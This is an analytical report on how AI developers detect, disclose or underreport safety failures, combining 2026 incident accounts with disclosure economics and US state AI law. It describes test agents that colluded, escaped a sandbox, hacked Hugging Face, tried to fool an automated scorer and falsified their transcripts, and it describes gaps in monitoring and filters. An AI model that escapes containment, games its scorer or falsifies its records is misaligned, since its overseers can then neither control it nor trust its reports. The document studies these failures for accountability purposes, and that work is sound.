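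Some of Anthropic's behavior would also be odd for a company trying to hide the speed-up. It had disclosed the five unexpected survey answers in the document it published with Opus 4.6, and it volunteered the missing one to METR. It gave METR the private report, including the sentence about plausibly exceeding two. It had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work, yet METR was able to publish the 1.97 figure. In June, according to Fortune, two Anthropic employees had publicly warned that AI systems capable of building their own successors "could come sooner than" expected.

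None of this rules out a milder bias, in which people who would prefer to be under a threshold accept a reassuring reading too quickly. Behn and colleagues faced a similar limit with the German banks, whose estimates were too low in ways that did not prove fraud. Dated drafts of the August report would be more informative than further interviews. If the first draft described the speed-up as roughly two and someone changed this after discussing what the threshold would require, the innocent explanations would be much harder to believe. If "not yet" was already in the first draft and someone added the doubt to the private version after a colleague objected, the public statement would look more like an oversight.

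## Faults that developers found themselves, and faults they missed

METR's reviewers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic gathering evidence that the company's own staff already had. According to The Decoder, METR has also said that to investigate an AI system's misbehaviour properly, outsiders need to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A developer can do all of this before anyone outside knows there is something to investigate, so some findings can only begin inside the company.

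### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI test unreleased models on cryptography to learn what the models can do. During such tests in 2026, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to make public and when.

Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), made the first announcement on December 2, saying that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day. Both assessments could be right, because a weakness that nobody can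 exploit today may still matter for secrets that must be kept for decades.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer federal standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

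The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the flaws only weaken the algorithms or break them completely. The companies also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check their claim to have told the government "promptly".

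Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and it saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Its confirmation is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, but independent cryptographers still can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

Outsiders could judge an earlier finding of the same kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme not yet in use. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that a complete attack like this is very easy to verify, because the discoverer can share code for anyone to run. Smaller improvements, such as one Anthropic found against a weakened version of the AES cipher, take far more expert effort to check.

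The December finding is strong evidence that a developer's own tests can reveal a dangerous capability. No outsider could have tested these models without the companies' help. It would be useful to know whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, there may be few others within reach of today's models, but if they found different ones, there are probably more. Biologists similarly infer that a lake holds many more fish when few of the ones they marked turn up in the second catch.

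### Errors in the training records

Some of the faults described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could have been found only through the company's training records. For example, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally let the reasoning Claude writes before it answers influence the rewards that models received in training. Anthropic monitors this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, which works only if training has not taught the model to make its reasoning look good. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates of the share of training episodes affected, which range from 0.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

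Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of this problem after believing it had removed almost all of them. An outsider would not have known about any of these sources. But since Anthropic has been wrong before about how many remained, it may well be wrong again.

Anthropic caught another error in a dataset it had built to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour. Because of a bug, the data also taught the model to behave badly. When someone wrote harmful text as if the model had said it, this early version was about twice as likely to continue it as Mythos Preview had been at a similar stage. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the error. Alder's engineer did something similar on a smaller scale when she checked why the grading program had marked correct answers wrong.

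### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had left vetting the contractors to outside vendors, and it concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out a would-be attacker.

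The gap lasted so long partly because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of anything they flagged. An engineer checking that record would have seen no alerts, just as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. South Wales Police created a similar blind spot by deleting the data on everyone whose face had not triggered an alert.

The other reason is that nobody was looking there. Anthropic writes that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so even a very careful assessment of the risks on its list would not have found this one.

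Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms only through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get direct access to Anthropic's models and used them for things other than their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the biology filters. Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it. The longer gap in the filters ended that same month. Investigating the tip may have led staff to that gap, though the timing alone doesn't establish this.

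Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and its own teams had typed on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

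Reading flagged transcripts can expose false alarms, but not dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The exercises offer a way to estimate how many it missed. For example, if they had produced 500 clearly harmful transcripts and Sonnet 5 had flagged 378, it would have missed about a quarter. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated conversations, and most of these were short.

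### Raising its own ratings

Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery had made it think other similar problems were more likely.

The company also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models act against people's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It thought its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating but wanted to allow for uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the change mainly to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July, with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 by Claude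 Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic did not produce this evidence and had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its report.

Anthropic's own monitoring would probably not have caught such behaviour. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors check all of some kinds of internal traffic, but only 0.2 percent of the kind in which the cyber incidents occurred. If an incident consisted of 100 requests and the monitors sampled at random, they would have about an 18 percent chance of checking at least one. In another case, an employee's agents were running without any monitoring when one deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this.

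Before publishing the August report, Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The model called the misalignment section largely faithful but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also said Anthropic could have described an important incident in general terms instead of redacting it entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but did not delay the report to address them. The model had an obvious conflict of interest, which it acknowledged, but this is the only one of these cases in which an internal check caught *favourable interpretation* and possible *selective disclosure*.

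### How OpenAI's test became an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure whether its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the test in a sandbox, a set of computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it turned off the safeguards that would have restricted them. Turning them off was good elicitation, and it would have been a reasonable precaution against underestimating the models if the sandbox had worked.

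OpenAI says it designed the sandbox around its understanding of the threat at the time. But relying on the sandbox meant assuming that the models could not break out, and this was an assumption about the same ability OpenAI was trying to measure. Many copies of the models, working as agents on separate tasks, found ways to communicate with one another, escaped the sandbox, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

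| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline after an outage |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
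| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems and connected it to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was behind the attack. OpenAI had seen the first signs almost eight weeks before it understood what was happening. Some people at OpenAI had part of the necessary information in May, but others were making the decisions in July.

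OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signs should have triggered a quicker response. It had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

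Leaving the monitors off was also harder to justify than turning off the other safeguards, because a filter that blocks a model's actions can lower its score, while a monitor that only alerts staff need not affect it. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing.

OpenAI found causes that an outsider would have struggled to find. Its training records showed that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI also found a problem with the test, which included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An agent that could not solve its task and would not give up had a reason to look for a way to cheat.

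### What METR added

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

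METR also explained the agents' motive somewhat differently. OpenAI emphasised that agents were looking for solutions online, whereas METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that was trying to tamper with the scoring.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands from the ones they ran. Insiders' greatest advantage is that they can read records nobody else can see, but the models may have altered those records.

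OpenAI set the scope of METR's work, which left out the incidents during training in May, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation. METR could therefore explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI's staff had failed to act on the early warnings, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that failure.

### Other developers went back and looked

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own past tests. According to Mowshowitz, it found that its models had open internet access by accident 141,006 times during one evaluation and broke into real websites in three incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also announced that its models had hacked real systems during testing. US congressman Greg Casar has asked Anthropic twice whether anyone noticed unusual activity in its tests before July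 23. He says Anthropic's first reply did not address the question.

Anthropic had the transcripts it needed but did not search them for this problem until a competitor showed that it was possible. This is a good argument for publishing incidents, and Anthropic gives it as one reason for describing its own failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents. It has also asked outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to follow stricter practices, because the incidents took place on their systems.

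### The September pause

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering and escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It resumed on October 1, and its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

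The September escape came less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to isolate its models better. OpenAI had investigated the previous containment failure at length and still missed the gap that led to this one. The escape doesn't show that the plan was bad, because some of the work was still under way.

OpenAI did better with GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI delayed the release on September 28 because its researchers were worried about the model. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied that it would avoid unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had named persistence as one of the causes of the July attack, so its staff knew to look for this problem and found it before release.

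### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that the company had tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed. The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but then refused to give details of every incident (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). According to the state, 27 incidents have been disclosed publicly (Radar Digital, *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests*, 2026).

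OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, and created a framework for disclosing further misbehaviour. The company thinks the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and says it will keep working with the attorney general.

No court has yet decided the case. If both of the state's figures are right, OpenAI had found more than 50 incidents that it had not made public. Some may have been trivial, since an agent that briefly opens a forbidden web page could count as a loss of control. But outsiders can't tell how many were trivial without the details that California says OpenAI withheld.

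### Which failures came to light, and how

| Fault | What brought it to light |
|---|---|
| Reasoning influenced training rewards | Anthropic's analysis of its training runs |
| Data taught a model to misbehave | Anthropic's checks during training |
| Contractors misused access to models | An outside tip |
| Agents worked without monitoring | The damage they did |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement, then an alert at OpenAI |
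| Claude broke into real websites during tests | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |

The developers were best at finding *honest errors*, especially when they had a record of what should have happened. They were much worse at noticing *a danger nobody thought of*, which they usually learned about from an outsider, another company's accident or the damage itself. Their records did then help them work out the causes. The cryptography finding shows that developers can also avoid *weak testing* when they know which ability they are looking for.

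None of the companies reported falsifying or deliberately hiding a result. These cases can't show how often that happens, because a company that is hiding something has chosen not to report it.

The table also leaves out every fault that nobody has found and every fault that a company has found but not disclosed. This makes it risky to compare developers by the number of faults they admit. Suppose one company has 20 faults, finds 12 and publishes them all, while another has 40, finds 5 and publishes 2. The second would look safer to anyone who saw only the published faults. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguard failures. Readers can't tell from this whether the rivals' safeguards worked, whether nobody checked them, or whether somebody did and kept the results private.

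## When a developer gains by underreporting

Outsiders could learn more from a company's silence if they knew what it stood to gain by keeping quiet. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly by modeling sellers who know more than their customers about a product's quality. These models are much simpler than any real AI developer, but they help predict when a developer will be tempted to hide what it knows.

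Suppose Alder suspects that Tern is over its biology threshold, and knows that such a finding will delay the release by six weeks. Alder has four ways to avoid publishing that finding. It can skip the trial with novices. It can run the trial badly, for example by giving the novices the version of Tern that refuses many of their questions. It can run the trial well and leave the result out of its report. Or it can publish a false result.

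Skipping the trial or running it badly is not underreporting, but it can leave the public just as badly informed as withholding the result or lying about it.

### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why companies should find it hard to hide bad results. Suppose many developers have measured their models' safety on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each developer can prove its result or say nothing, and customers pay more for safer models.

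If nobody published, customers would treat every model as average, at 0.5. Any developer with a result above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Customers would then know that the silent developers were all below 0.5, and would treat them as 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by publishing too, which would lower the average of the silent group to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing.

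If AI worked like this, governments would hardly need to require disclosure. But customers have to notice what is missing and hold it against the company, and there is some evidence that they don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and how much its documentation covered safety and other governance topics. The paper counted keywords, which is a crude measure, and people who download a model can test it themselves. Still, these users do not seem to penalize developers much for leaving information out.

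### When a company might have nothing to hide

Customers also have to know that every company has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some companies have no result and can't prove that, others can hide bad results by staying silent.

Let q be the share of developers with no evidence, and let t be a cut-off. Developers with a result above t publish it, and those with a result below t stay silent. The silent group then contains two kinds of developer. A share q of all developers have no evidence, and their models average 0.5. A share (1 − q)t are hiding a result, and their models average t/2. The average safety of the whole silent group is therefore

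[q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t].

A developer exactly at the cut-off should do equally well whether it publishes or stays silent. If it publishes, customers treat its model as t, and if it stays silent, they treat it as the average of all silent developers' models, so that average must equal t. Multiplying out gives (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the positive solution is t = √q/(1 + √q).

When half of developers have no evidence, t is 0.41, so 41 percent of the developers with evidence withhold it. Customers treat a model whose true safety is 0.1 as if its safety were 0.41, because they can't tell whether its developer withheld a result or never ran the test.

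| Share of developers with no evidence | Developers with evidence stay silent below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% |

As ignorance becomes more common, a developer with evidence becomes more likely to hide it, but each silent developer looks less suspicious.

For Alder, q depends on which piece of evidence it wants to hide. Outsiders know that frontier developers test their models on biology questions, so a system card with no such test would look odd. Few would expect a trial with 40 novices, so if Alder left the trial out, it would look like a company that had never run one.

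After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had had no such incidents. When Meta later disclosed incidents, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had known about them in July or had only found them in a later review.

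### A duty to publish can discourage testing

Governments could respond by making companies publish whatever they find. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that this can backfire, because companies choose whether to test.

Suppose the novice trial costs almost nothing, and Alder thinks it equally likely to produce a reassuring result or a worrying one. A reassuring result would bring in $20 million of extra business, and a worrying one would cost $60 million. If the law forces Alder to publish any trial it runs, customers who see no result will conclude that there was no trial and treat Tern like any other untested model, so Alder will neither gain nor lose. Running the trial would cost Alder $20 million on average (half of $60 million minus half of $20 million), so it doesn't run one.

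Without the law, customers who know how cheap the trial is will suspect that a company that publishes no result ran the trial and disliked what it found. If they treat silence as a worrying result, staying silent costs Alder the full $60 million. Alder then does better to run the trial, since it has an even chance of getting a result worth publishing.

This depends on customers being very suspicious. If they find it plausible that Alder never ran the trial, as in Dye's model, Alder can run it and publish only good news. A duty to publish prevents that, but it also leads developers to skip some tests. The example also leaves out other reasons Alder might have for running the trial, such as learning whether Tern needs better filters. A government that wanted tests run and their results published would have to require both, which is one argument for compulsory audits.

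Some developers have promised to test their models in certain circumstances, but what those promises require can be disputed. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When Model Republic asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. This doesn't show that Google skipped a test it had promised. But if a new mode of an old model never counted as an update, a developer could greatly improve its product without having to test it again.

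### Testing just enough

A company that runs a weak test, unlike one that skips the test, has a result to show anyone who asks, and that result will probably be reassuring.

Suppose Tern succeeds at a dangerous task on 10 percent of attempts, and Alder will lose $100 million if it sees a success. If Alder runs one attempt, it has a 10 percent chance of seeing a success, so it loses $10 million on average. If it runs 22 attempts, the chance rises to about 90 percent and the average loss to about $90 million. Stopping after one attempt saves Alder about $80 million on average, and if that attempt fails, Alder can truthfully report that Tern failed.

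A duty to publish results does little about this, because Alder can meet it by publishing the result it already has. Outsiders would also need to know how hard Alder tried to elicit the model's capabilities. Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers under-elicit their models and share too little for outsiders to tell how badly. Even the people responsible may not be sure whether they stopped at one attempt because of the deadline or because they liked the result.

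### When a lie doesn't pay

A lie is riskier than a weak test, because someone may be able to prove that the company knew the truth. Let V be what Alder gains from a lie that nobody discovers, L what it loses if someone does, and p the chance of discovery. On average the lie is worth

(1 − p)V − pL.

If honesty is worth zero by comparison, the lie doesn't pay when pL is at least (1 − p)V. Adding pV to both sides gives the condition

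p(V + L) ≥ V.

Suppose releasing Tern six weeks early is worth $100 million. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the chance of discovery has to be at least about 99 percent to deter Alder. If discovery would cost Alder $10 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and investors' trust, a chance of about 1 percent is enough.

This assumes that Alder loses the $100 million if someone discovers the lie. If Alder has already sold access to Tern for six weeks and can keep the money, the lie is worth V − pL, and a $1 million fine could not deter Alder even if discovery were certain.

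*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses a similar condition for AI agents that report to one another, and adds the cost of preparing each report. This is sensible because faking a convincing trial may take more work than describing a real one. If the fake costs Alder $5 million more, the chance of discovery needed to deter it falls from 99 to 94 percent. However, the paper's final formula appears to contain a sign error. It adds the extra cost to the gain from lying instead of subtracting it, so more expensive lies come out as harder to deter, while the payoffs the paper starts from give the opposite result.

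### Making it cheaper to confess

A government can also reward companies for reporting themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that it can do this without making the offence more attractive. Suppose the fine for a violation is $1 million and the chance of detection is 30 percent, so an offender expects to pay $300,000. If the government lowers the fine to $290,000 for companies that report themselves, every offender will report. Each expects to pay almost as much as before, so breaking the rule is hardly more tempting. The government also no longer has to investigate those that confess. Unlike the race for leniency among cartel members, this works on a company that acted alone.

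The discount for confessing has to be large when detection is unlikely. A company with a 5 percent chance of being caught expects to pay only $50,000, so it will stay silent if confessing costs more than that. Besides the fine, a confession can attract lawsuits and bad publicity.

Kaplow and Shavell's offender has usually already benefited from the offence when it decides whether to report, but Alder gives up the $100 million if it reports before the release that Tern is dangerous. Even if reporting carries no penalty, Alder gains by it only if p(V + L) is more than V, the same condition that deters a lie. Reduced penalties could therefore encourage a developer to report that a model escaped last month, but they would do much less to encourage it to report a finding that would delay next month's release.

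### What California and New York require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

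| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can the public request incident reports? | No | No |

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) is the source for the New York deadline and the secrecy of the state's reports, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) is the source for the fines. California will publish anonymised totals of its incident reports every year from 2027.

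A company violates SB 53 if it skips a test that it promised to run in its own framework. But the company decides what to promise, and the law sets no minimum standard for how thoroughly it must test. Alder could run the novice trial outside its framework and would not have to list it among the results, although leaving the trial out might still make the report misleading.

The rules on redaction are stricter. A company may remove trade secrets and some other sensitive material, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years. In terms of Dye's model, a labelled gap shows outsiders that evidence exists, so the company can't pass for one that has none, as it could if it omitted the material without a label.

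SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Alder wrote only that Tern scored below the expert average, it could defend the statement as true and reasonable. The state would have to show that the statement was misleading and that the exemption didn't apply. Managers who misjudge their financial controls benefit from the same difficulty of proof.

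According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill added this exception and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. For a developer with $100 million to gain, the difference between the two fines is small.

| Loss if discovered | Chance of discovery needed to deter a $100 million lie |
|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, or a first violation in New York) | 99% |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York) | 97% |
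| $10 million (SB 53 before the amendments) | 91% |
| $1 billion | 9% |
| $10 billion | 1% |

A company that repeated the lie in several documents might owe several fines, but it would take a hundred fines to match the gain. The fines are therefore likely to matter less than the other consequences of being found to have lied.

The chance that underreporting is discovered depends partly on what governments can check. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. But California's SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections, and only the attorney general can sue for the fines. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates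 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit could raise the chance of discovery there, depending on what it can see.

### The attack that may not have counted

SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is injured or dies, and other harm counts only if it reaches the level of a catastrophe. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

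KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, partly because it happened during an evaluation. The Institute for Law & AI was more cautious. It thought the exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. It was less sure that the agents had been deceptive, and thought a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest thing to show. METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts would strengthen the argument for deception, but not for catastrophic risk.

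Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack. If the law doesn't require developers to report such incidents, they can stay silent about them, and the annual totals won't include them.

### A disputed breach

A month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the case, which concerned a newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them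 in place.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

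The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Other critics, including Mowshowitz, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

This case matters even if OpenAI did not lie. The company wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. If its interpretation was reasonable, it broke no promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Such vague frameworks make violations harder to prove, even when all the facts are public. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary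 safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### Reasons to tell the truth

Lying can cost a developer far more under other laws than under SB 53. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged violations. At that rate, 40,000 violations would be needed to reach $100 million, so surrendering profits could matter more, because a company that has to give back V has less reason to lie.

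The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, said the company had been transparent about the attack and had strengthened its safeguards. Other states may also sue. In August, a group of attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law.

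The threat of lawsuits can also discourage candour. The complaint cites OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control as evidence against the company. American companies that admitted to weak financial controls ran a similar risk. An AI developer reading the complaint might control its agents better, or it might keep fewer records of what they do.

Reputation gives developers another reason to disclose. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers want to reassure policymakers and may compete to look responsible. Disclosures also create a record that outsiders can compare with later claims, which makes future lies riskier. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of how a company uses its models can help competitors, and that admitting to little human oversight can attract regulatory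 scrutiny. An honest company could therefore withhold the same facts as one with something to hide.

Employees are probably the greatest threat to a company that lies. Suppose each person who knows about Alder's novice trial has a 2 percent chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reveals it is about 10 percent if 5 people know and about 45 percent if 30 know. If discovery would cost Alder $1 billion, 5 people are just enough to make the lie unprofitable on average. If discovery would cost only $10 million, 30 people are far too few. Alder could reduce the risk by telling fewer people, or by testing so weakly that nobody learns anything worth revealing.

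In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A California Assembly analysis of an earlier bill quotes them as saying that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". SB 53 now protects some employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway.

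These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Other employees keep their general right to report violations of the law, but a salesperson at Alder who heard about the novice trial might have no protection under SB 53 for reporting a danger that broke no rule. The law also doesn't protect a biologist who takes the result to a newspaper.

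### Reasons to exaggerate

Developers can also gain by making their models sound more dangerous than they are. A model that can break into well-defended computers is probably good at other kinds of programming, so a warning about it can also advertise the model. Exaggerating the danger may help a company raise money, justify keeping its methods secret, or win support for rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. A safety team may prefer to overstate a risk because people will blame it more for missing a disaster than for delaying a harmless product.

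GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a warning can be good publicity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity, while the company maintained that this did not trigger the disputed safeguards. Altman may only have been reporting the result, but outsiders should give a warning more weight when the company gives something up by issuing it. If Alder calls Tern dangerous and delays it for six weeks, it gives up $100 million, so the warning is unlikely to be just publicity. Alder gives up very little if it calls Tern dangerous but releases it the same day.

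SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to exaggeration as well as understatement. Exaggeration would be hard to prove, because a company that overstated a danger could say it was being cautious.

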